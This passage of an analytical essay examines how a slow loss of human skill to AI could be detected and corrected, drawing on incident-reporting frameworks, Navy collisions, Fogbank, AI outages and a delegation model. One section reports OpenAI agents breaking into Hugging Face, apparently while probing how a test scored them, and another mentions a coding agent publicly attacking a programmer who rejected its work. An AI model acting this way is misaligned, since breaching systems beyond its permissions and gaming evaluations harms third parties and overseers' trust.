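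They then applied the framework to ten documented cases. Five qualified for escalation: a state-sponsored hacking campaign, a wave of sexual deepfakes, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two led to a lower-level alert. In one, a platform for AI agents had left a database exposed, and in the other, an AI coding agent had publicly attacked a programmer who rejected its work. They discarded the other three: military targeting systems, OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, and an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI.

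The case of psychological harm most resembles a loss of skill. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A single conversation would not have been serious enough to escalate. The problem still qualified for escalation because the framework allows an assessor to combine cases with the same root cause and judge the total.

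That success is less certain than it looks. Escalation required level 4 on a severity scale, and neither the psychological harm nor the deepfakes reached level 4 in any category when the assessors applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no way to combine those scores, so the escalation seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement that the total was severe. The assessors were also testing their own framework, on only ten cases, and acknowledged that other people might have decided differently.

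Their explanation of why rules miss harm is more useful here than the score. They found four patterns in current laws, each of which would affect the hospital report.

1. Most of the laws apply only after confirmed harm. The World Health Organization, by contrast, requires countries to report a single case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads. In the hospital region, the clearest harm might come when the software failed, by which time the skill would be gone.
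2. They assess incidents one at a time. If twelve hospitals each saw a small fall, none might think it worth reporting. The EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms require a firm to combine incidents that share a root cause.
3. They set thresholds that nobody can apply, or that exclude too much. Developers have no measure of "serious harm to a person's health", while California's limits of 50 people or $1 billion are clear but very high. The financial rules use several moderate limits, such as a failure that affects more than 10% of users or lasts longer than 24 hours.
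4. They treat every problem as an event with a beginning and an end.

### Standing conditions

Some harms continue at low severity across large populations, with no identifiable beginning or end and no single incident to isolate. Gomez and colleagues called these standing conditions, and gave as examples psychological harm from chatbots, gradual manipulation and the slow erosion of reliable information. They pointed out that an ordinary trigger cannot work for such harms, because it would either go off constantly, so that people learned to ignore it, or never go off. They proposed tolerance-based monitoring, in which an unusual change in the rate or severity of the harm prompts action.

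They did not discuss loss of skill, which only partly fits the description of a standing condition. It has no clear start and affects many people, but a standing condition involves harm that is already happening. Doctors who have lost some of their skill may do little harm while the software works. Much of the danger lies in what would happen if the software failed, so loss of skill is closer to what the OECD calls a hazard. A rule that covered standing conditions but still required present harm could therefore miss it.

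Gomez and colleagues argued for compulsory reporting because, they said, the developer sees the warning signs of most AI incidents first and has the least incentive to report them. OpenAI could count worrying conversations because it had records of them. But it has no record of how well its users work without ChatGPT. Compulsory reporting would do little to reveal a loss of skill, because developers don't have the information.

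Sidhu and colleagues noted that developers may be unable to detect harms with diffuse effects, and that discovering these depends on reports from the people affected. Relying on such reports is reasonable when a chatbot has misled or distressed someone. But a doctor who has become worse at spotting signs of disease may not know it, like the pilots who scored below the standard in the simulator.

### A break-in with a date and a victim

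Investigations of sudden AI incidents can be quick. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI and two outside organisations that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on 26 August. By comparison, the BEA took more than two years to explain what the pilots of Air France 447 had done.

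OpenAI was examining its own agents, much as a provider would under Article 73. METR described its work as a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. It reported that the agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, which suggests it could study detailed records of what they did. It also addressed the cause, finding that the agents seemed mainly to have been trying to understand how a test was scoring them.

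METR and Redwood were organisationally independent of OpenAI, but unlike the NTSB they had no legal right to demand records. A private research group needs to be invited in or at least given the data. OpenAI also had no legal duty to respond to their findings. California's Act would not have provided an outside investigator either. It lists cyberattacks by a model without human supervision, but they count as catastrophic only above the limits of 50 people or $1 billion.

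Even so, the case had nearly everything the corrective loop needs at the start. Hugging Face knew someone had broken in and had good reason to find out who. There was a date, there were records, and there was a company to question. Hugging Face was also an organisation, and Richards and colleagues found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get fuller responses than individuals do. In the hospital region, by contrast, the people who might suffer are future patients, who don't know they have anything to complain about.

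### Who could investigate a loss of skill?

No existing body has this job, but several have some of the powers it would require. These powers vary between countries, so what follows describes the usual arrangement.

Professional licensing bodies are the closest equivalent to the regulators who changed pilot training. A medical board can generally require doctors to show that they are competent, and it can suspend those who aren't. If it made them pass a test without AI every few years, doctors throughout the region would have to keep in practice. But licensing bodies mostly deal with complaints about individuals, and a patient is unlikely to complain that a doctor has become slightly less observant. They also have no power over unlicensed occupations, such as programming and most office work. A board that set the training rules would lack the independence of an air crash investigator.

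Education ministries have the most control over learners, for whom the evidence of harm is currently strongest. A ministry can usually make state schools hold exams without AI and can change the curriculum if the results are poor, so it could detect a loss of skill and correct it. It has much less influence over people who have finished their education. If it has spent heavily on AI for classrooms, it may be reluctant to discover that pupils are learning less.

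National statistics offices can survey a random sample of the workforce, including people without a licence. In some countries, people must by law answer certain surveys. But the offices mostly ask about jobs, hours and pay, and seldom test what people can do. They can't order a hospital or a law firm to change anything, and confidentiality rules generally prevent them from passing on a named person's answers. They could provide the loop's signal, but somebody else would have to act on it.

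Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, know the most about AI systems. Their access to models depends largely on agreements with developers, and they have no authority over how hospitals train doctors. They mainly test whether an AI system is dangerous, but in this case the system is working well and the problem is that the people who use it are losing skill.

The health authority itself may be the best investigator available. It already has the results that revealed the decline, and it can order its hospitals to do more examinations without AI. But it is not fully independent, since it presumably chose the software. Its decisions also would not bind other regions.

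### Would a new investigation board help?

A board modelled on the NTSB could provide the missing independence, but most proposals for AI focus more on reporting incidents than on investigating them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the field and found investigation still "immature". An American advisory committee had recommended a system for reporting adverse events, members of Congress had proposed voluntary reporting to the government's standards agency, and a United Nations advisory group had called for a global system. Sidhu and colleagues described a proposal by Dixon and Frase for compulsory reports that would include near misses. Each report would state the type of incident, the harm, who was affected and the technical details.

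Under these proposals, an investigation starts from an event that happened or nearly happened. Wei and Heim likewise define an incident as an event that caused or could have caused harm. A board with that remit could have investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. The health authority could show the board a graph of falling detection rates, but could not identify an event for it to investigate.

Wei and Heim studied nine other industries and found, in line with Annex 13, that a single system rarely serves both learning and punishment. They also described how the United States tracks harm from pesticides, which can affect farm workers and consumers far from where anyone sprayed. Officials have managed to monitor this widely spread harm by using information from workers, doctors, hospitals, laboratories, poison control centres and several government agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics.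 But losing a skill, unlike pesticide poisoning, doesn't make people ill, so it gives them no reason to see a doctor and start a record.

Ledford suggested that epidemiology might suit harm to workers better than incident reporting. An epidemiologist can investigate because a disease has become more common in one town, without knowing when it began or which case was first. A board that worked this way would need the legal power to open an inquiry when a rate changed, and access to results from work done without AI.

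## Events that could expose a slow loss of skill

An investigation board that can act only after an event might still be enough, because a slow loss of skill may itself cause events. Sooner or later an AI service will go down for a week, or doctors who are out of practice will miss a disease and a patient will die. If that happened early enough, it could do for other professions what the two crashes of 2009 did for pilots. One precedent is the US Navy, which let its officers' training in ship handling decline and rebuilt it after two fatal collisions.

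### How an event gets a problem onto the agenda

Governments act on some problems and ignore others for decades. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon explained this with three "streams" that mostly run separately. The first is conditions that people have come to see as problems. The second is proposals, which specialists draft and argue over for years whether or not anyone in power is listening. The third is politics, including elections and the public mood. A government usually acts only when somebody brings all three together. Kingdon called the short period when this is possible a policy window.

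A policy window can open after a focusing event, which is a sudden, harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at the same time. Kingdon doubted that such an event could do much alone. He thought it had the most effect when it confirmed something people already suspected, or when a similar event soon followed. The FAA had published its draft training rule a month before Colgan 3407 crashed, so a proposal was already available.

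In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) tested the idea on natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of the events changed which issues dominated discussion in their field. They could also prompt interest groups to organise, and these groups often tried to widen or contain the issue. A company has little chance to keep a problem quiet when everyone learns of it at the same time.

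An event can put a problem on the agenda without changing policy. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to different kinds of politics. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil along the Alaskan coast in 1989, public anger ended what Birkland called a fourteen-year logjam over legislation. Hurricanes mostly led to discussion of relief for victims, while earthquakes led to discussion of how to reduce future damage. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he attributed this difference to the broad, cohesive coalition behind earthquake policy.

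An AI outage also invites a form of relief, which is restoring the service and compensating customers. Somebody has to argue that the staff should have been able to work without the AI. In aviation, unions, trainers and investigators make that argument after a crash. Medicine has similar groups, but most office work doesn't. Birkland also noted in *Lessons of Disaster* that professionals knew about the danger of earthquakes outside California, while the public was much less aware of it. Researchers who study deskilling may similarly find that their work attracts little attention until something goes wrong.

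### Crises that build for years

Most of the events in this research have a date, but *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) describes the creeping crisis, which has no clear beginning or end. It develops over a long period and threatens something a society values or depends on. Smaller events give some warning of it. Public attention comes and goes, and the authorities never fully deal with the threat. People may fail to notice the crisis, or may all agree that it is urgent and still do too little.

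The definition of a creeping crisis fits loss of skill better than the "standing conditions" of Gomez and colleagues, because it includes threats that have not yet hurt anyone.

Even many events may not lead anyone to correct a slow loss of skill, because in a creeping crisis officials may treat each event as a separate emergency and think the danger is over when it ends. The thirteen airliners that lost their airspeed readings before Air France 447 fit this pattern, since all of them landed safely and each crew's trouble looked like a fault in the probes. However, Boin and colleagues themselves called the creeping crisis ill-defined and understudied. They describe how such a crisis can go uncorrected but don't estimate how often this happens.

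### The Navy's collisions

In 2003 the Navy closed the months-long classroom course that taught new officers to handle ships, and gave them computer discs to study on board instead. Experienced officers were supposed to teach them the rest between other duties. The Navy brought back about eight weeks of classroom teaching in 2012. In addition, ships based in Japan were so busy that their schedules left no time for training.

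The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned about those schedules in May 2015. It later reported that by June 2017, 37% of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired, more than five times the share two years earlier. Some of the expired certifications covered seamanship.

In January 2017 the cruiser Antietam ran aground near its base in Japan, and in May the cruiser Lake Champlain collided with a South Korean fishing boat. Both accidents were minor, and nobody died. On 17 June the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship, the ACX Crystal, off the Japanese coast, killing seven sailors. On 21 August the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, near Singapore. That collision killed 10 people and injured 48, according to the NTSB, which investigates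 major marine accidents as well as air crashes.

The Navy investigated first. In its summary, published in USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), it called the Fitzgerald collision avoidable and blamed "an accumulation of smaller errors over time". gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report* listed basic failures by the crew, who had not planned for safety, kept a proper watch or used their navigation tools properly.

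The NTSB put more of the blame on the Navy as an organisation, finding that the probable cause of the McCain collision was weak oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. The crew believed they had lost steering, but they had transferred it to another console on a touch-screen system they didn't properly understand. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) reported that they were also overworked and exhausted. The NTSB's 2020 report on the Fitzgerald again criticised the Navy's oversight of training.

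The collisions also led the Navy to measure unaided ability. In early 2018 it gave a simulator test to 164 junior officers who were qualified to take charge of a ship's bridge. Examiners had no concerns about 27, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. The scores show that the weakness went well beyond two crews, but not how far standards had fallen, because no earlier group had taken the same test.

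The Navy then lengthened its courses, bought more simulator time and required officers to log their hours at the controls. It also introduced ten assessments over an officer's career, some of which an officer must pass to continue. The logs and assessments are now permanent. By August 2019 the Navy had carried out more than 100 recommendations, according to Navy Times. That November the GAO found that the Navy had greatly expanded training but could not yet judge whether the changes had worked. Regulators had similarly changed stall training without a baseline to compare against.

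This is good evidence for the objection. The Navy had let a skill decline for years, an event exposed the decline, independent investigators traced the event partly to training, and the Navy still had enough experienced officers to rebuild the skill. But this happened only 14 years after the course closed and after 17 people had died. The GAO's warning in 2015 and the two minor accidents had not been enough, and the Fitzgerald collision did not prevent another one nine weeks later.

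This loss of skill was also easier to deal with than most losses of skill to AI would be. The Navy had cut the training through a specific, dated decision, so it knew what to reverse. It employed every officer concerned, so it could order them to retrain. Its crews had to steer the ship themselves, with no other system to switch to when they got into difficulty.

### A material nobody could make

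A loss can also come to light when somebody needs the skill again. In the 1980s the United States made a classified material called Fogbank for the W76, a nuclear warhead that submarines carry on Trident missiles. According to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the plant that made Fogbank closed after workers finished the last W76 in 1989. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank.

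The GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, an audit from 2009, reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, had kept few records of how it made the material. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had demolished the production buildings, except for a small pilot plant. The NNSA recognised this at the outset, and had until September 2007 to deliver the first refurbished warhead.

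The agency made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider an easier substitute. But the new plant opened about a year late. Work in the pilot plant stopped in 2003 when the agency moved the money to other programmes, and resumed only on a smaller scale. The agency also dropped the substitute in 2000 because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. Yet its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that it could do something again just because it had done it before.

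In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed by a year, to September 2008. TWZ, drawing on a journal published by the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, reported that the problems arose because the new process made a purer material than the old one, and the warhead needed one of the old impurities. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records and evidently hadn't learned from them that the impurity mattered.

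The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. The NNSA spent $22 million on fixing the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready during the delay. It certified the revised process in 2008, eight years after the decision to restart.

People disagree about whether this was a loss of skill. An NNSA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times, in *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*, that the department had not lost its crucial skills. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that the GAO had found bad management, not missing expertise. The GAO did conclude that the agency might have avoided the delay by following its own plan, but the agency needed that plan only because its staff no longer knew how to make the material. According to official answers the Center published, retirements made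 the task harder, but the new Fogbank is at least as good as the original.

Fogbank is a partly encouraging case, because a planned need exposed the loss seven years before the deadline and nobody was hurt. Engineers also rebuilt the process after most of the original workers had gone, which Bainbridge might not have expected. However, they had to recover only one material, the customer was willing to pay for it, and the agency still had some records and a pilot plant.

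An organisation can also respond to such a need without recovering the skill. The NNSA no longer made a plastic for another weapon, the B61 bomb. It spent $11 million trying to develop a better material but couldn't produce one that worked. The military then relaxed the requirement, which allowed the agency to use the original plastic, and the agency took it from old bombs it was dismantling. The B61 programme met its deadline even though the NNSA still wasn't making the plastic.

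### What an AI outage would have to do

Outages are the obvious equivalent for AI, because they leave people to manage without the tool. An outage can expose a loss of skill only if it lasts too long for people to wait it out and they have no similar tool to turn to. Somebody also has to trace the poor results to lost skill, not just to the missing tool.

How long an outage must last to expose a loss of skill depends on how long the work can wait. An emergency department can't put off its patients for an afternoon, but a researcher can leave a paper for a month. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea, six of them students, to work without one for four days and keep a diary. Some put tasks off until the study was over or gave them up. Others accepted lower standards, including a graduate student who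 stopped worrying about perfect English in her emails to her professor. One student said she wouldn't have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

All ten participants said that using AI had held back their skills, and one described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". But Oh and colleagues warned against reading the difficulties of those four days as a decline in skill, because participants had built their routines around the tool. They were right to be cautious, since a person who has planned a day's work around a chatbot will be slow without it even if he has forgotten nothing.

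Tracing poor results to lost skill requires an earlier measurement. After a month of mistakes without the tool, the manager of the invented insurance office would probably conclude, correctly, that the office needs it. To discover that the staff had become worse, she would need to know how well they once worked without it. Researchers could see that customer support agents kept some of their gains during outages because the company had recorded the agents' work before they had the assistant.

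### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using data on more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. The study also reported greater use of tools for getting round the ban.

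Kreitmeir and Raschky's later study, *The heterogeneous productivity effects of generative AI*, covered 36,000 GitHub users and reached a different result. Less experienced Italian programmers wrote more and better code in the days after the ban. Experienced programmers showed no systematic change except for small effects on routine work such as resolving reported problems. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) took these findings as a sign that ChatGPT may have been making beginners worse. *Beyond Code* (2025), a paper on language models in software development, noted a marked fall in the number of problems programmers closed, but no significant overall effect during the short study period.

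The larger study deserves more weight, so the famous 50% drop is probably not reliable. Neither result is strong evidence about lost skill, because ChatGPT had been available for only four months and few programmers could have forgotten how to program that quickly. Programmers could also get round the ban or use another coding tool. A similar ban today would be a better test because they have had years to become dependent, though they also have far more tools to switch to.

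### Outages since 2025

Outages of AI services have become common. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, analyzed 3.72 million problem reports that American users made between January 2025 and April 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Ookla*, 2026). It counted a major disruption on any day when reports about a service exceeded ten times their normal daily number. The leading AI services had six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

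Claude accounted for 39 of those 51 days, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Someone who lost Claude could therefore usually open ChatGPT. One participant in the Korean study already switched assistants even in ordinary work, going from ChatGPT to its rival Grok when they wanted another view, instead of asking a colleague.

Even a short outage can make people think about their dependence on AI. After Claude failed on 24 February 2026, a startup founder joked that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%, and added that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. NDTV reported the joke in *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"*, but nobody had measured productivity. His remark about typing is more informative, but it is evidence of how little he practised, not of how well he could still write code.

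Sometimes the substitutes fail too. The Egyptian news site El Balad described an outage in which users reported trouble with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the coding tool Cursor at the same time. The companies had not explained it, and the report mentioned speculation about a shared fault in cloud services or internet providers. Ookla's lead analyst warned that businesses using AI take on the risks of the cloud provider as well as those of the AI company. An outage that leaves people with no substitute is therefore plausible, but it would expose a loss of skill only if it lasted longer than they could wait.

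### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A US government order led to the longest withdrawal of an AI model in 2026. The government issued the export control order on 12 June, citing national security, a few days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model. Market Realist's *Why Was 'Fable 5' Banned?* (2026) reported that the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for everyone. According to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

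The suspension of Fable 5 lasted long enough to be a real test, but it did not meet the other conditions. The model had been out for only a few days, too short a time for anyone to become dependent on it, and users still had Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how users' work changed during the suspension.

IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that a group called BridgeMind retested Fable 5 after its return and saw its debugging score drop from 86.2 to 25.9. The group blamed new safeguards, which passed many requests to an older model. Nobody has verified the scores, and they measure the software's performance rather than the skill of the people who use it.

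The order did show that a government can withdraw a leading model overnight. If a future order covered every advanced model for six months, employers would soon learn what their staff could do without one.

### November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a run of large failures gave the public a reason to ask whether engineers could still keep their systems working. Microsoft's office software went down, and Hanna and Muldowney, in *Why is Everything Breaking?*, put the number of workers affected at 430 million. The FAA then stopped all flights in the United States for several hours. Several large banks and a classified network at the National Security Agency also had outages. These were focusing events by almost any definition, and people began arguing about the cause within days.

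Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blamed the outages on enthusiasm for AI. He wrote that executives had made bad decisions because of it, officials had weakened security, and software engineers were "getting soft" from lack of practice. Allen, an engineer himself, admitted that he had approved code he should have reviewed more carefully.

Breck-McKye (2026), in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level*, argued that the trouble began before AI coding tools. About ten years earlier, he wrote, companies had begun to rent computers from cloud providers and build software from free components written by strangers. Programmers no longer needed to know the details, and firms replaced specialists with generalists. On this account, AI has worsened a loss of skill that was already under way.

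Other explanations have little to do with skill. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, suggested that AI systems were finding security flaws faster than before and that companies were causing failures as they rushed to fix them. Hanna and Muldowney mainly blamed technical debt, the problems that build up when programmers write code quickly and never tidy it up. But they also thought that companies that laid people off had lost unwritten knowledge of their own systems.

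These are all opinions, and none comes from an investigation. The known facts about the separate failures give little support to a common cause. Hanna and Muldowney reported that officials blamed the grounding of flights on newly installed fibre-optic cable. Breck-McKye thought a network configuration error had probably started the Microsoft outage, but the details were confidential. The departure of people who understood the systems may have made either fault harder to repair, or it may have made no difference.

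The process of correction has therefore stalled at its third step, finding the cause. Hanna and Muldowney called on Congress to investigate the FAA's failure, which it has the power to do. They didn't expect private companies to publish an explanation, since a company that has laid off programmers and invested in AI is reluctant to admit that this was a mistake. An airline must hand over its flight recorders after a crash, but no similar rule applies to a software company after an outage.

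Companies sometimes investigate such failures privately. In *A spate of outages*, Marcus cited a Financial Times report that Amazon held an engineering meeting after outages related to AI. A meeting like that could improve how one company reviews its code, but other companies won't learn from it unless somebody publishes the findings.

### When the lesson is reliability

Investigating an outage can also produce a correct finding that makes the loss of skill worse. If investigators conclude that a tool was unreliable, the natural remedy is a more reliable tool or a second one. After the February outage, a user quoted in Hindustan Times' *Founder says productivity across Silicon Valley dropped 90% during brief outage* recommended a backup provider and one day a week of writing without a model. The day without a model would help people keep their skills, but firms would lose a fifth of the week's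 assisted work. The backup costs only a subscription, so most firms will probably buy it and skip the practice.

Suppose a firm uses a tool that is unavailable 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If it adds a second tool that fails just as often but independently, both will be down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. The second tool gives customers much better service and is worth the money, but it also cuts the time staff spend working unaided from about 88 hours a year to less than one.

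A loss of skill can also be exposed when a tool is working but gives a wrong answer. If an AI system and the doctor checking it both miss a tumour, an investigator might find that the software was at fault and the doctor was out of practice. The software company can correct the software for every hospital at once, while retraining doctors takes years. A hospital that updates the software without retraining its doctors will have fewer errors, but the doctors will have even less reason to look closely.

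After Air France 447, the aviation industry changed the airspeed probes and pilot training, because pilots would still have to take over whenever the autopilot disconnected. A firm with two AI tools may never require its staff to take over when one fails. If a fault in a cloud service that both tools rely on stopped them for a month, the staff would have to do all the work after less than an hour's practice in the previous year.

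## Whether a loss would be found in time to reverse it

If both of a firm's AI tools failed for a month, a few employees who still knew the job could do the urgent work and teach the others. A firm without such employees could hire some, unless the whole profession had stopped practising. A profession can rebuild a lost skill only if the detection delay and the correction delay together are shorter than the recovery window, which starts when the skill begins to decline. Nobody appears to have measured all three periods for any skill that people now hand to AI, so a worked example has to use invented figures.

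### How much time a profession has

Suppose a profession's unaided ability falls at a constant rate, and the profession can rebuild it while at least 40% of the original ability remains. If the rate is r a year, the share remaining after t years is e^(−rt). The window closes when that share reaches 0.4, so

recovery window = ln(1/0.4) / r ≈ 0.916 / r

If the decline is 5% a year, the window for reversing it is about 18 years, and at 10% it is about 9. Aviation took about ten years to get from the crashes of 2009 to the last of its new training requirements. A profession that took as long would have about eight years to notice a 5% annual decline, but it could not correct a 10% decline in time even if somebody noticed on the first day.

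| Yearly decline | Recovery window | Time left to detect it, if correction takes ten years | Ability remaining at that deadline | Time left to detect it, if correction takes five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 46 years | 36 years | 49% | 41 years |
| 5% | 18 years | 8 years | 66% | 13 years |
| 10% | 9 years | None | – | 4 years |

If the decline is 5% a year, somebody has to recognise it while the profession still has two-thirds of its ability. By then an employer may have seen only improving results, as the manager of the insurance office did.

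The 40% limit matters as much as the rate. At a loss of 5% a year, the window would be 32 years if a profession could rebuild from 20%, and 10 years if it needed 60%. The ten-year estimate for the correction delay may also be too short. Almost 23 years passed between the FAA team's warning in 1996 and the training deadline in 2019, which is longer than the window at 5% a year with the 40% limit.

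The correction delay ends only when the new training works, which can be later than when it starts. In the simulator experiment by Casner and colleagues, seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training. These seven handled the three instrument failures no better than the others.

A constant rate also poorly describes the loss of a skill through retirement. In the earlier example, careers last 40 years, and people trained before AI score 80% while newcomers score 60%. If rebuilding the skill requires 40% of the profession to have learned the job without AI, the skill can no longer be rebuilt after 24 years. The average score would then be 68%, only 12 points below where it started. A regulator who watched only the average might think there was no deadline, because the average can never fall below 60%.

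### A model of skill and delegation

Three engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, tried to calculate when a loss of skill becomes permanent. Their model follows two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, as a share of full skill, and D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The first equation gives the speed at which skill changes:

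dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

Everything before −β describes learning, and α is the learning rate. The factor (1 − D) is the share of tasks people still do themselves, so people who delegate everything learn nothing. The factor (H + ε) makes learning faster for people who already know something. Park and colleagues set ε at 0.01 to allow a little learning from scratch through schooling. The factor (1 − H) slows learning as people approach mastery.

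The last term, βHD, describes forgetting. People forget at rate β, in proportion to how much skill they have and how much they delegate.

In the main simulations, α is 0.05 and β is 0.03. A person with a skill of 0.8 gains about 0.005 in each time step if they delegate a tenth of their tasks, and loses about 0.021 if they delegate nine-tenths.

The second equation describes how delegation changes:

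dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when K is greater than their own skill, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. The second term adds social pressure, which increases with D̄, the average delegation in the population, and is scaled by δ. The product (1 − D)D makes adoption start slowly, speed up and then level off.

Together, the equations produce a feedback loop. People who delegate lose skill, which widens the gap between them and the AI and gives them more reason to delegate. When K is below 1, the model has two stable outcomes, full skill with no delegation and no skill with total delegation. Where a population starts determines which one it reaches.

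Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 time steps at values of K from 0.50 to 0.99, starting with a skill of about 0.8 and delegation of about 0.1. When K was below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It ended at 0.594 when K was 0.85, at 0.162 when K was 0.90 and at 0.045 when K was 0.95. Park and colleagues put the critical threshold for K at about 0.85, where skill fell most steeply.

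People kept more skill when the AI sometimes failed, because they then had to practise. With K at 0.9, skill ended at 0.127 when the AI never failed and at 0.346 when it was unavailable in a quarter of the time steps. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI had a similar effect, raising final skill from 0.159 to 0.305. These are large improvements, but a profession at either level would still be below the 40% limit in the earlier example.

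The direction of this effect is more credible than its size. When the AI fails 5% of the time, skill is 0.16 in the main text but about 0.35 in the supplement's description of what looks like the same case.

The threshold also depends on the model's settings, and changing them moved it between about 0.82 and 0.92. The supplement shows that the same settings can lead to different outcomes if people start with different levels of skill. Park and colleagues said the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the threshold, which they called "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact".

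They nevertheless compared the threshold with real AI systems, dividing each system's scores on four professional and academic tests by expert human scores. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 if its disputed bar exam result is marked down, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold were real, leading models would have crossed it by 2024. No one could predict from this when a collapse would come, because a time step in the simulation has no fixed length in months or years.

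Other models of the same process have no threshold. In *The Comfort Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who delegates 3% of a skill each day and practises 1% settles at about 25% of peak ability, or at a higher level with more practice. Researchers would need to track people's unaided ability for years, under different amounts of delegation, to find out which kind of model is right.

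### Where the forgetting rates come from

Even the forgetting rates are less secure than Park and colleagues suggested. They calculated four of them from declines reported in published studies, using the formula β = −ln(1 − decline)/time. Each rate comes from one decline over one period, so it can't show whether skill fades steadily, quickly at first or suddenly at the end. They acknowledged that a fit to one time point tests nothing. A fifth rate comes from school test scores. The fourth column below extrapolates each rate to the point where 40% of the skill remains.

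| Skill | Decline used | Forgetting rate | Time until 40% remains | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics with a chatbot | 17% in 4 sessions | 0.047 a session | 20 sessions | A gap between two groups of students |
| Colonoscopy | 21% in 12 weeks | 0.02 a week | 46 weeks | Detection rates in two sets of patients |
| Finding the way without GPS | 30% in 36 months | 0.01 a month | 8 years | A correlation among 13 people |
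| Flying | 38% in 240 months | 0.002 a month | 38 years | Probably the share of 16 pilots who made one error |
| National mathematics scores | Fitted to 102 scores | 0.004 a year | 229 years | Scores and internet adoption in 15 countries |

The first rate comes from a trial that Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) originally reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* shows that the 17% is a gap between two groups of students, not a fall from an earlier score. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, the chatbot group hadn't learned the underlying concepts deeply enough. Park and colleagues therefore used a failure to learn as a measure of how fast people forget.

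They also cited the trial as early support for their prediction about recovery, writing that students who kept up some practice "recovered fully". They meant the students who used the guided tutor, but there is no evidence in the trial that those students had lost any skill.

The colonoscopy figure matches the relative fall in the Polish study. But at the fitted rate, the doctors would have lost 60% of their ability within a year, whereas the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial showed no significant decline in more than two years.

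For GPS, Park and colleagues relied on *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020). Its authors, Dahmani and Bohbot, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual mazes and retested 13 of them about three years later. Those who had used GPS for more hours in between tended to show a worse change in score on one part of one maze task, with a correlation of −0.68. Park and colleagues took this to be consistent with a 30% decline, but a correlation doesn't show how far anyone's ability fell. It could be −0.68 even if all 13 people had improved, as long as heavier GPS users tended to improve less.

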